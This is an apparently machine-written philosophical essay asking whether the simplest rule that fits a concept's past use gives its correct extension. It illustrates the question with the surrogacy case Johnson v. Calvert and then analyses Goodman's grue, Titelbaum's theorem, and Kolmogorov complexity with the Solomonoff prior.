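# Is the simplest extension of a concept the correct one?

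## The proposal that the simplest rule fitting past use is the correct one

People learn where a concept applies from a limited number of examples. Nobody has sorted every possible object into chairs and non-chairs, or every possible woman into mothers and others. Many rules agree with all the sorting people have done so far but disagree about cases nobody has met yet. According to the simplicity proposal, which is an old idea, the correct rule is the simplest one that fits. The proposal has a following in philosophy and science, and it matters in practice to people who train AI systems on examples.

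The concept of a mother shows how the difficulty arises. For nearly all of history, the woman who gave birth to a child had also produced the egg, so nobody had to decide which of these facts made her the mother. In vitro fertilization made that a real question, because doctors can fertilize one woman's egg outside the body and implant the embryo in another woman. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California decided which of two such women was a child's mother. Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. Anna Johnson agreed to carry an embryo made from Calvert's egg and the sperm of Calvert's husband for $10,000. Relations broke down during the pregnancy, and both sides sued to establish who the parents were. California recognized only one "natural mother" per child, under a statute from 1975, when surrogacy disputes were virtually unknown.

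Johnson's lawyer appealed to the ordinary meaning of "mother". According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), he told the court that it "tortures the English language" to say that a woman who was never pregnant meets the traditional definition of a mother. He was right that traditional mothers had been pregnant, but they had also been genetically related to their children, and Johnson was not genetically related to the child she carried.

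Past use is the finite record of cases to which people have applied, or refused to apply, a concept. The extension of the concept is the full set of cases, old and new, to which it applies. A candidate is any rule that agrees with all or nearly all of past use and determines whether the concept applies in new cases. The intended extension is the one meant by the people who used or taught the concept.

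People can intend a word or rule to cover cases they have never thought of. The California court made this point with a burglary conviction in which the planned felony was the fraudulent sale of securities. The legislature had probably never imagined such a burglary when it wrote the statute, but the statute covered it. It is much less clear whether the intended extension of "mother" covered the case of Johnson and Calvert.

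### A table with sixteen extensions

Suppose that the label is "natural mother" and that cases differ in only three yes/no features. A is whether the woman gave birth to the child, B is whether she set out to raise the child as her own, and C is whether she either gave birth or provided the egg, but not both. Past use covers the four cases where C is "no", and in each of them the label applies exactly when A is "yes".

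| Example | A | B | C | Past use | "A" | "A differs from C" | "B if C, otherwise A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears and raises her genetic child | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bears her genetic child for others to raise | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adopts | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Has no connection to the child | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
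| Bears a child from a donated egg, to raise it | yes | yes | yes | none | yes | no | yes |
| Anna Johnson | yes | no | yes | none | yes | no | no |
| Crispina Calvert | no | yes | yes | none | no | yes | yes |
| Donates an egg | no | no | yes | none | no | yes | no |

There are 2^8 = 256 ways to label all eight cases. Past use fixes four labels, which leaves 2^4 = 16 possible extensions. For any unseen case, eight of these extensions include it and eight leave it out, so a majority vote among them always ties. The number of possible extensions grows quickly as features are added. With ten features there are 1,024 cases, and a record covering half of them would leave 2^512 extensions, roughly a 1 followed by 154 zeros.

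If A means "gave birth" and C means "did exactly one of giving birth and providing the egg", then the rules "A" and "A differs from C" agree on every case in the record and disagree on every case outside it. "A differs from C" is a roundabout way to say "provided the egg", though it looks contrived. For example, a woman who did exactly one of the two things and did not give birth must have provided the egg. So two rules can have the same extension and very different lengths. People call an extension simple when some short rule picks it out.

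The court held that when the woman who gives birth is not the woman who provided the egg, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child that she would raise as her own. In the table this is "B if C, otherwise A", the longest of the three rules. The majority reasoned that the child would not have existed without the Calverts' plan, and that a rule based on intention gives children more certainty about who must care for them. It did not consider the rule's length. Justice Kennard, dissenting, objected that California law required a choice between the women but supplied no standard for making it, and she would have decided by the best interests of the child. Her test is not among the sixteen extensions, because a child's interests are not a function of A, B and C. Real disputes can involve features that nobody thought to record, so sixteen understates the number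 of possible extensions.

### The argument

The simplicity proposal would cut the sixteen down to one. As an argument it runs:

1. There is a non-arbitrary measure of simplicity.
2. One fitting candidate is simplest by that measure.
3. Past use is accurate enough for the right extension to fit it.
4. Being simplest makes a candidate correct, or reliably indicates that it is.

Therefore the simplest fitting candidate is correct. (If simplicity only indicates correctness, the conclusion should really be "very probably correct".)

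Anyone who hopes to get the right extension by training a machine on past use needs a further, practical premise:

5. Trained systems that prefer simple rules prefer them by that same measure.

Each premise can fail separately from the others, and the toy table already puts pressure on some of them.

The crudest measure of simplicity is the number of features a rule mentions. By this measure, "A" is the simplest rule that fits the record, since "always yes", "always no" and every one-feature rule built on B or C contradict it. But "provided the egg" is as easy to express in English as "gave birth", and if it is added as a feature, two one-feature rules fit. They give different answers about Johnson and Calvert, and premise 2 fails because they are tied for simplest. Dropping one of the features from the vocabulary would break the tie, but it would mean giving up premise 1, since the choice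 of which to drop looks arbitrary. The best-known example of this dependence on vocabulary is Nelson Goodman's invented color word "grue", which matches "green" on everything observed so far and departs from it afterward.

Simplicity can also be measured in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which concerns the number of kinds of entity it postulates. Improving one often worsens the other. By postulating Neptune before anyone could observe it, astronomers added an object to the solar system but kept the laws of celestial mechanics simple. A rule for a concept can involve the same trade-off if adding a new category makes the rule shorter.

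Premise 3 concerns errors. If people have mislabeled even one of the four recorded cases, the right extension is not among the sixteen. Allowing for up to one mistake raises the number of possible extensions from 16 to 80. Simplicity then also has to determine when a simple rule that contradicts one recorded case is better than a more complex rule that fits all four.

### Three readings

Much depends on the "or" in premise 4. The California court faced a similar ambiguity in an old legal maxim that gestation "demonstrates" the mother. Giving birth might be what makes a woman the mother, or it might be excellent evidence of a genetic tie, which nobody could check directly in earlier centuries.

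Simplicity could be related to correctness in two ways. On the constitutive reading, a rule that fits past use is correct because it is the simplest, and there is no further fact for it to match. On the evidential reading, something else makes a rule correct, such as what people meant, and simplicity is a sign of it. A third reading, the predictive one, says only that learners, human or artificial, tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits, whether or not it is correct.

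A classroom shows how they differ. A teacher has "provided the egg" in mind, but every example she gives is a traditional family, and her pupil finds "gave birth" simpler. The predictive reading implies that the pupil will learn "gave birth". On the evidential reading the pupil has made a sensible guess and missed. On the constitutive reading, with the pupil's measure of simplicity as the right one, the pupil has the concept correct and the teacher is mistaken about her own word. That last result is hard to accept, at least where the teacher could have said what she meant if anyone had asked. (Saul Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus", an operation that matches addition on every sum anyone has worked so far, is about whether there is any fact as to what she meant.)

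The constitutive reading does better where nobody meant anything definite. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts are like this at their edges, and he called this open texture. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies. They quote a dictionary entry by Simon Blackburn, which calls it fruitless to search for the "real" mother when different women provide the egg, carry the pregnancy and raise the child. Speakers can then decide whether the word covers the new cases, let it take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

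If Blackburn is right about "mother", the evidential reading does not apply, because there is no correct answer for simplicity to be evidence of. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that past use and simplicity together determine what past use alone leaves open. This is consistent but has an awkward consequence in *Johnson v. Calvert*. If the simplest rule is correct by definition, the majority's concern for certainty and the dissent's concern for the child's welfare were both irrelevant to who the mother was. One could say that the judges were making new law rather than interpreting a word, but they described their task as interpreting the statute's term "natural mother".

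The evidential reading needs a reason to think that simple candidates are more often right, and past use cannot supply it. Write D for the record, and E1 and E2 for two of the sixteen extensions. By Bayes' rule,

P(E1 | D) / P(E2 | D) = [P(E1) / P(E2)] × [P(D | E1) / P(D | E2)].

Both extensions fit the record perfectly, so the last ratio is 1, and the odds after seeing the record equal the odds before it. Suppose someone starts by halving the probability of a rule for each feature it mentions. "A" is then twice as probable as "A differs from C", and remains so however many more traditional families are added to the record. The preference for simplicity comes from the starting probabilities and has to be justified on other grounds.

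Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity is evidence for truth. Richard Swinburne, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that it is, and that this is an ultimate principle known without experience. Elliott Sober holds that appeals to parsimony are only as good as the background assumptions of the particular inquiry. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

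Sober's position allows a reason to expect simplicity in concepts, though it may not allow one in physics. People made their concepts, and people have limited memories and have to teach their children quickly, so the rules they mean are probably ones they find manageable. This is a reason to expect intended extensions to be simple by human standards, which are narrower than the non-arbitrary measure of premise 1. It also makes premise 5 harder to satisfy, because a machine would have to share those standards.

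Evidence about what learners choose bears only on the predictive reading. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), human annotators picked the best of three hypotheses for a set of observations. They were instructed to choose one that accounted for the observations and was as concise as possible, and to settle close calls by conciseness. If a language model agreed with these annotators, that would show that it also tends to choose short explanations. It would not show that short explanations are true, because the instructions made conciseness one of the criteria for the best hypothesis.

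### Why the proposal attracts people

Part of the proposal's appeal comes from the sciences. Newton's first rule of reasoning was against superfluous causes, and Einstein described the aim of science as covering the most facts from the fewest axioms. When the editors of a volume on simplicity surveyed 25 recent Nobel laureates in economics, almost all who replied said that simplicity played a role in their research. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) goes further and treats unification as a form of conciseness, and explanatory power too on one influential account. According to the paper, scientists can start with different, legitimate estimates of a hypothesis's complexity, and they mostly come to agree because accumulating evidence makes the gap in complexity between hypotheses plain.

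This probably does not carry over to concepts. A physicist can run an experiment in the disputed region, but in the toy table only labels for cases where C is "yes" would help. Those labels don't exist until people decide such cases, and how to decide them is what people wanted guidance on.

The proposal is also easy to apply. It doesn't require further information about the unseen cases or working out what a legislature had in mind, and a machine can carry it out. In 1978 Judea Pearl wrote that the emerging science of machine learning often had the stated goal of finding the simplest hypothesis consistent with the sample data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which quotes him, attributes such arguments to practical concerns, namely how much computation is needed and how well predictions carry over to new data.

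Most of AI safety's vocabulary for the problem of new cases comes from Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He explains it in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview. Model splintering happens when the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept beyond that point. Sometimes a concept has one clear extension, as the Newtonian concept of energy did in relativity. "Temperature" has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of hot and cold. Armstrong mentions choosing an extension based on simplicity as one way to extrapolate, alongside human feedback and others, and says nobody yet knows which will work best. Some training methods postpone the choice by generating several extensions.

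Most new cases are much easier than Johnson's. Armstrong's example is a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car. Color makes no difference under the simplest rule or in people's judgments, and thousands of agreements like this make the proposal look reliable. Armstrong would also ignore a rule that matches the ordinary one until some irrelevant date and then reverses, unless there were evidence for the reversal. Hardly anyone would disagree. But neither woman in *Johnson v. Calvert* was relying on such a rule. Giving birth and providing the egg are both plain, relevant facts that take only a few words to state.

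## Grue and the dependence of simplicity on vocabulary

A rule that takes one word in one language may take ten in another. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman used this fact to raise a problem about evidence in lectures at the University of London in May 1953. His subject was prediction, but the argument applies to any attempt to prefer one rule to another when both fit the record, so it bears on premise 1.

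### Grue and bleen

Pick some time t in the future. Goodman (1983), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the book that grew out of the lectures, introduced two color words, which amount to this:

- grue: green if someone examines the thing before t, otherwise blue
- bleen: blue if someone examines the thing before t, otherwise green

An object doesn't have to change color to be grue. An emerald that a jeweler examined last year and found green is grue, and it will still be green and grue after t. A blue stone that nobody looks at until after t is also grue.

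Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and all were green. Since t has not arrived, all were also grue. If a thousand green emeralds support "all emeralds are green", then by the same reasoning a thousand grue emeralds support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. Examining more emeralds before t doesn't help decide between the two claims, because each new green emerald is also grue.

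People knew long before 1953 that a pattern can continue in more than one way. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, traces the point to David Hume in 1748 and William Stanley Jevons in 1874. The natural response is to dismiss "grue" as a trick word with a date hidden in it. In Norton's account, what was new was Goodman's answer to that response. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define the English words like this:

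- green: grue if someone examines the thing before t, otherwise bleen
- blue: bleen if someone examines the thing before t, otherwise grue

These definitions are correct, because a thing that nobody examines before t is bleen exactly when it is green. They also have the same form as the first pair, so to this speaker "green" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. "Grue" has every formal merit in the other language that "green" has in English, such as being short.

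Goodman called a predicate projectible if people may legitimately extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. His new riddle of induction is the problem of explaining what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not. A grue-like candidate is any rule that matches the ordinary rule on all observed cases but differs from it on unobserved ones.

### The same swap in the table of mothers

In the earlier toy table, A is giving birth, B is setting out to raise the child, and C is doing exactly one of giving birth and providing the egg. We can replace A with a feature A*, meaning "A differs from C". C is "no" throughout past use, so A and A* agree there and the record fits both equally well. But the one-feature rule is now "A*", and the old rule has become "A* differs from C". The new vocabulary is also ordinary, since A* just means "provided the egg".

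The California court's rule, "B if C, otherwise A", has the same form as "blue if unexamined, otherwise green". If we call this rule M and its counterpart, "A if C, otherwise B", N, then M and N stand to A and B as grue and bleen stand to green and blue. Someone who starts with M and N can define A and B by formulas of the same form.

| Extension | Features A, B, C | Features A*, B, C | Features M, N, C |
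|---|---|---|---|
| Gave birth | A | A* differs from C | N if C, otherwise M |
| Provided the egg | A differs from C | A* | not N if C, otherwise M |
| The court's rule | B if C, otherwise A | B if C, otherwise A* | M |

Each vocabulary distinguishes the same eight cases, but each makes a different extension the simplest. The rule that the majority chose in *Johnson v. Calvert* is the longest of the three in the first vocabulary and the shortest in the last. The majority also gave M a two-word name, "natural mother", and a law student who learned the term after 1993 might never have thought of it as a compound. This weakens the objection that M is too artificial to count as a basic feature.

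Counting features therefore can't be the non-arbitrary measure that premise 1 requires unless something makes one vocabulary the right one to count in. Philosophers have looked hard for something that does. Norton mentions a 177-page annotated bibliography on grue, published in 1994.

### Attempts to disqualify "grue"

Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic was one of Goodman's targets, wanted to admit only purely qualitative predicates, whose meaning involves no particular time or place. *Counterfactuals and Grue* explains that Goodman's second pair of definitions answers Carnap by showing that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words one begins with. Carnap could insist that greenness is qualitative in itself, whatever language people speak, but he would then need a way to tell which properties are qualitative in themselves.

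The ban would also exclude good predicates. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, recalls living in three different places, one after another, as a graduate student. "At home" picked out a different location in each period, but anyone could safely have predicted that he would be at home at the end of the day. He also points to Aristotelian physics, in which things naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles beyond it. Newton and others had to discover that the same laws hold in both regions, so it would have been wrong to impose that uniformity on inquiry from the start. The ban also excludes none of A*, M and N in the table, because they mention no time or place.

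More recently, *Why Doxastic Dependence Defeats Grue* (2019) argued that "grue" is unprojectible because the evidence that the emeralds are grue depends on evidence that someone examined them before t. Christopher Dorst had objected that this gives no language-independent difference between "green" and "grue", and the article disputes his argument. Whoever is right, the idea doesn't help against "provided the egg", because a laboratory can establish genetic parenthood without knowing who gave birth.

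Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. "Green" is projectible because people have used it in a great many past projections, whereas they have hardly ever used "grue". In his view, categories become the right ones by becoming entrenched.

One difficulty is that science sometimes does well to drop an entrenched term. In the late eighteenth century "phlogiston" had been in use longer than "oxygen", and Titelbaum observes that this would not have helped a chemist decide which to rely on. Another difficulty is how to measure entrenchment. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* asks when two past hypotheses count as the same one, and whether an experiment that someone can repeat at home thousands of times a day should count as much as one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. The same problem arises in the table. "Gave birth" has a far longer record than "provided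 the egg", which favors Anna Johnson. But people have also spoken of blood relations for as long as anyone knows, and it is unclear whether that was the same predicate under an older name.

Entrenchment is more promising for words than for emeralds, because the meaning of a word depends on how people have talked, and the color of an emerald doesn't. A defender of the simplicity proposal could use entrenchment to choose the vocabulary and then pick the shortest rule stated in that vocabulary. But this measure of simplicity would be relative to the history of a particular community, so it would fall short of the one described in premise 1.

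W. V. Quine argued that people are born with a sense of similarity shaped by evolution, and that science gradually replaces it with better-founded kinds. Such classifications include "green" but not "grue." But evolution cannot fully explain why we favor "green," because until t, a creature that expects grue emeralds behaves just like one that expects green emeralds, so natural selection could not have favored either.

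Innate similarity also depends on the creature. Titelbaum notes that human color groupings depend on facts about the retina, and that "odorless" may long have seemed a natural category, although the chemicals people can smell have almost nothing in common. A rational species with different senses would start with different groupings and draw different conclusions from the same evidence. But if a teacher and her pupil share a sense of what resembles what, the pupil can use it to guess what she means, even where it is a poor guide to chemistry. That would support the evidential reading, with simplicity judged by a human standard.

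### Facts and measurements

Norton thinks the symmetry between the two pairs of words defeats itself. If facts outside the definitions distinguish green from grue, a decent account of induction can use them. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including color, but they don't consistently share grue-like properties. This justifies inferring that all emeralds are green from the fact that some are, but it doesn't justify the same inference for grue.

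Alternatively, someone could rewrite the whole of science in grue-like terms, so that every fact favoring "green" has a counterpart favoring "grue". Norton compares this with an old thought experiment in which everything doubles in size overnight. If only sizes changed, people would notice that light took longer to arrive from the Sun. But if all durations also doubled and all masses halved, the speed of light and Planck's constant would keep their numerical values, and, leaving gravity aside, the change would be undetectable by any law of physics. Norton regards the doubled and undoubled worlds as one world under two descriptions. Anyone who disagrees has to believe in a difference that cannot be described in physics. Likewise, "all emeralds are green" in the original science and "all emeralds are grue" in the completely rewritten one would describe the same emeralds, and no account of induction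 should favor one over the other.

This is a good answer to the claim that every account of induction must fail, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a measure of simplicity. Norton acknowledges that people learned the fact about gems by induction, and he holds that no universal scheme of inductive inference exists, only local facts that support particular inferences. On that view, the facts give us reason to prefer green to grue, and the length of the rule gives no independent reason.

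The argument also doesn't carry over easily to mothers. Giving birth and providing the egg are different facts, not one fact under two descriptions. Nothing like the regularity about gems connects the label "mother" to one of them in the disputed cases. The most likely candidate for such a regularity would be a fact about people, such as that kinship words usually follow descent. If that were true, it would favor Crispina Calvert no matter how many words it took to state her rule.

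Luigi Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, first posted in July 2025 and later expanded, tries to keep simplicity and base it on measurement. He begins with an extreme form of the problem, in which anyone can bundle all of a theory's assumptions into a single symbol Ξ and write the theory as "Ξ = 0". The theory then has one hypothesis, however complicated it was before. Scorzato replies that people can't measure Ξ directly. A direct measurement gives a central value and a convex region of uncertainty around it, meaning a region that contains every point between any two of its points. For example, a single thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C".

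This applies to an emerald that someone first examines very close to t. The instrument reads green, with a little uncertainty about the wavelength, and the clock cannot show whether t has passed. The uncertainty forms one small patch when plotted by color and time, but two separate patches when plotted by grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if t has not passed and bleen if it has. So the observer directly measured color and time, and a theory about grue needs extra words to define "grue" in terms of them. Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in their shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent to the original and preserve what is measurable and how precisely.

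This gives a real asymmetry between green and grue, but it exists because actual instruments respond to wavelength. That makes it one of Norton's distinguishing facts, not a feature of the rules themselves. Scorzato also concedes that the boundary between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional, and he says he aims to describe which theories scientists rule out, not to explain why they must be right to do so, which leaves the evidential reading without support.

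Applied to the concept of a mother, this measure favors neither giving birth nor genetic parenthood today, because a midwife can observe a birth and a laboratory can test for genetic parenthood. A century ago only the birth was observable, so the measure would have favored it. If the simplest rule by this measure is correct by definition, the invention of a blood test may have changed who counts as a mother in cases that nobody had yet encountered.

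### Titelbaum's theorem

These proposals all bring in something besides the evidence and the form of the rules. Titelbaum proved that this is unavoidable, for any relation of the form "evidence e favors hypothesis h1 over hypothesis h2". He makes four assumptions:

1. If e favors h1 over h2, it does not also favor h2 over h1.
2. The relation sometimes holds when e, h1 and h2 are logically independent, so that any combination of them could be true or false together.
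3. The relation is neutral among properties. If swapping predicates turns h1 into h2 and h2 into h1 while leaving e equivalent to what it was, then e favors neither. (The language has to be rich enough to express whatever structure in the hypotheses and evidence matters.)
4. However many properties a language has words for, there is always another property independent of them.

Given the first and last assumptions, the second and third contradict each other. A relation that is neutral among properties can never favor one hypothesis over another in an independent case.

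The proof works by redescribing the possibilities, as one of Titelbaum's examples shows. Someone draws a ball from a well-shaken urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, and the number is at most 5. This seems to favor "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7", since three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are between 4 and 7. Among these five, 1 and 3 fit only the first hypothesis and 4 fits only the second. Adding an unrelated coin toss and counting "4 with heads" and "4 with tails" as separate possibilities makes the count two each. Among the numbers the evidence rules out, 9 fits only the first hypothesis and 6 only the second, so those counts are already equal.

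We can now exchange 1 with "4 with heads", 3 with "4 with tails", and 9 with 6, leaving everything else in place. This turns each hypothesis into the other without changing the evidence. Titelbaum shows how to construct a language, as expressive as the original, in which swapping two predicates makes this kind of exchange. If the relation is neutral among properties, the evidence can't favor "odd" after all.

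"4 with heads" is indeed only half as likely as 1, but that is a judgment about which possibilities deserve equal weight, and a relation that is neutral among properties cannot include it. For the same reason, the result extends beyond formal logic. Titelbaum applies it to any process that takes evidence and two hypotheses and returns a verdict, including intuition and informal judgment, and he expressly includes the search for the simplest theory consistent with the evidence. If such a search favors green over grue, it must have favored some properties over others before any emeralds were observed. People cannot learn from the evidence which properties to favor, because they would need a method of weighing evidence to do so, and the theorem applies to that method too.

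A defender of objective evidence can give up the third assumption and say that some properties really are special. David Lewis's natural properties are the best-known candidates. The defender must then explain how anyone knows which properties are special. Perhaps people know this independently of experience, although their beliefs about fundamental kinds have changed a good deal since Aristotle. Or perhaps the special properties determine what the evidence favors even if nobody can tell. Titelbaum finds this hard to believe, because followers of Copernicus could tell that the evidence had come to favor a Sun-centered system while they still had mistaken ideas about the basic categories of astronomy.

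Titelbaum gives up the second assumption. He thinks that, except in cases of entailment, evidence favors one hypothesis over another only relative to something the reasoner supplies, such as a language or a set of starting probabilities. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

Titelbaum says the best objection to his result is that the theorem covers only simple languages, with names, one-place predicates and words like "and" and "not", but no "all" or "some". Evidence might begin to favor hypotheses only once it has more complex logical structure. He answers that creatures with only simple evidence would then have no grounds for any prediction beyond what they could deduce. The objection also has little force in the table of mothers, because its record is a list of four labeled cases, and with only eight kinds of case every candidate is a finite list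 too.

### What a fixed vocabulary settles

Once a vocabulary is given, the ranking of extensions by simplicity is no longer a matter of opinion, because anyone can count the features. People who share a language usually share a vocabulary for those features too, so they don't notice that the ranking depends on it.

The dependence of simplicity on vocabulary is less of a problem for concepts than for physics. A physicist wants to know what emeralds are like, whatever words people use, but a question about a concept may be about what certain people meant, and then it is reasonable to measure simplicity in their own vocabulary. This does not always give an answer, since "gave birth" and "provided the egg" are equally simple ways to extend "mother" in ordinary English.

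A defender of premise 1 could argue that vocabulary has only a limited effect on simplicity. Someone who lacks a word for A* can define it once and then use it freely, so a rule's length in two vocabularies can differ by no more than the length of the definitions needed to translate it. Measuring rules by program length makes this limit precise. The limit helps when the rules are much longer than the definitions, but in the table they are about the same length, so the choice of vocabulary can still change which rule is shortest.

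## Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of encoding

In the toy table, each of three vocabularies made a different extension the simplest. Computer science has a measure that seems to depend less on vocabulary. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by only a limited amount, and some writers think this makes the measure objective. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call it "essentially objective". Li and Vitányi, in *Philosophical Issues in Kolmogorov Complexity*, write that the puzzle about grue emeralds "disappears under this paradigm".

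### Program length and the Solomonoff prior

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program for any other computer, and each one amounts to a choice of language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x on a universal machine U is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U produce x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

An extension can be such an object. If we go down the rows of the toy table and write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", "gave birth" becomes 11001100, "provided the egg" becomes 11000011, and the California court's rule becomes 11001010. All three begin with 1100, which records past use. They differ in the last four digits, which represent cases nobody had labeled, so extending the concept means continuing the string.

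The Solomonoff prior turns program lengths into probabilities. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length) and adds up the weights of all the programs that produce x:

P_U(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all p with U(p) = x

This is the probability that U would produce x if someone wrote its program by tossing a coin. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and a particular 11-bit program has half that chance. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. To predict the next digit of a sequence, one takes the programs whose output starts with the digits seen so far and compares the total weight of those that continue with 0 with the total weight of those that continue with 1.

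Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates the appeal of measuring simplicity by program length with two Python programs. One prints zeros forever and takes two lines. The other prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and it takes six lines because it has to count. Someone who has seen ten zeros and measures simplicity in Python will therefore expect another zero.

### The invariance theorem

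Different machines can disagree about program lengths, but only up to a point. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run another machine's programs. Because U is universal, it has an interpreter q for V, so running q followed by any program p on U gives the same output as running p on V. Putting q in front of the shortest program for x on V, which has length K_V(x), gives a program for x on U with length |q| + K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than that, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |q|. The same argument with an interpreter r for U on V gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |r|. The larger of |q| and |r| can serve as c.

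The interpreters don't depend on x, so c stays the same however complex x is. If c is 500 bits and the shortest program for x is a million bits long, the choice of machine changes that length by at most 0.05%.

But one has to choose the machines before the object. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that otherwise the object's complexities on the two machines can differ by any amount. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If we toss a coin a million times and write down the results, an ordinary machine almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits to print them. We can then build a second machine that prints exactly this string when its input is "0", and that runs whatever follows an initial "1" as a program for the ordinary machine. The second machine is universal because it can run every program of the first with one extra bit,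 and it can print the million random digits from a one-bit program.

### Green at 40 bits and grue at 60

Suppose that on machine U the rule "all emeralds are green" takes 40 bits and a grue-like rule takes 60, because it also has to specify a date and what happens then. If we count only the shortest program for each, the prior odds favor green by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to 1.

Suppose c is 500 bits, about 62 characters of plain text. On another machine, the green rule could be up to 500 bits longer than on U, and the grue-like rule up to 500 bits shorter. The invariance theorem therefore guarantees that two rules have the same order on both machines only when their lengths on U differ by more than 2c, or 1,000 bits, and these two differ by 20 bits.

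Müller's trick produces a machine, V, that reverses the order. V outputs the grue-like rule when its input is "0", and when its input starts with "1", it runs the rest on U. On V the grue-like rule takes 1 bit and the green rule takes 41, so the odds are 2^40, or about a trillion, to 1 in favor of grue. V can run any of U's programs with one extra bit. To run V's programs, U needs the 60-bit grue-like rule and some code to tell the two kinds of input apart. If that code takes less than 440 bits, program lengths on the two machines differ by no more than the 500-bit constant.

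The choice of encoding can still matter for much more complex concepts, because the gap between the candidates has to exceed 1,000 bits, whatever their total length. A program that recognizes chairs might take a million bits, which makes 500 bits seem negligible. But two candidates that agree on all past use can share nearly all of their code, and a rule for chairs with one odd exception may be only a few dozen bits longer than the rule without it.

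The problem is worse for the table of mothers. Any eight-digit string has a program that spells it out, so the sixteen possible extensions can differ by only a few bits on an ordinary machine. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, shows that for any finite set of hypotheses, the choice of language completely determines their relative probabilities under the Solomonoff prior. This remains true after any finite amount of data, as long as the hypotheses all fit the data. So for each of the sixteen extensions, there is a universal machine on which that extension is the simplest.

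### The convergence reply and Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth bases this reply on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two people give probability zero to exactly the same events, each should be certain that their predictions will converge as they see more of the same data. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

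Emeralds are a rough example of this. There is a grue-like rule for every date on which the color might switch, and the weights of all the rules add up to at most 1. If the green rule has weight w, at most 1/w rivals can have a weight of w or more. Each date that passes without a switch rules out another rival, and the total weight of those that remain shrinks toward zero. Eventually everyone expects the next emerald to be green, though this can take a very long time. On a machine where the green rule takes 540 bits, w could be about 2^(−540). The limit on the number of rivals with at least as much weight as green would then be about 2^540, which is far more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

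Each rival keeps its full advantage until its own date arrives. After a thousand green emeralds, the odds are still a million to 1 for green on U and a trillion to 1 for grue on V, because both rules predicted all thousand. Neth grants the convergence result for the sake of argument but notes that it gives no reason, after any finite number of green emeralds, to expect the next one to be green.

This is a more serious problem for concepts than for emeralds. Once the date arrives, anyone can look at an emerald and see what color it is. Convergence requires a continuing supply of labels, and a new kind of case has no labels yet. In the table of mothers, they arrive only once courts start deciding the new cases. Two machines may well agree after that, but only because the courts' decisions supplied the answer.

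The known limits on error have the same weakness. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that, for a sequence generated by a deterministic program, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A few hundred mistakes hardly matter when predicting a billion digits, but a court deciding a single case can get it wrong and still be well within the limit.

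Another well-known defect of the Solomonoff prior is that nobody can compute it. There is no general way to tell whether a short program that has run for a very long time will eventually print x or run forever, so someone searching for the shortest program that prints x can never be sure of having found it. Defenders reply that people can approximate the prior, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time.

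Neth's dilemma is that this reply undermines the one about convergence. A 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam shows why. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence in which every digit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of no more than one half. The predictor never does better on this sequence than a coin toss, and it gives the whole sequence probability zero. Another predictor may give that sequence a positive probability but give probability zero to a different one. The two then disagree about which events have probability zero, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to them. According to a later result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which Neth cites, at least one of them must then give positive probability to the two moving toward complete disagreement as they see the same evidence.

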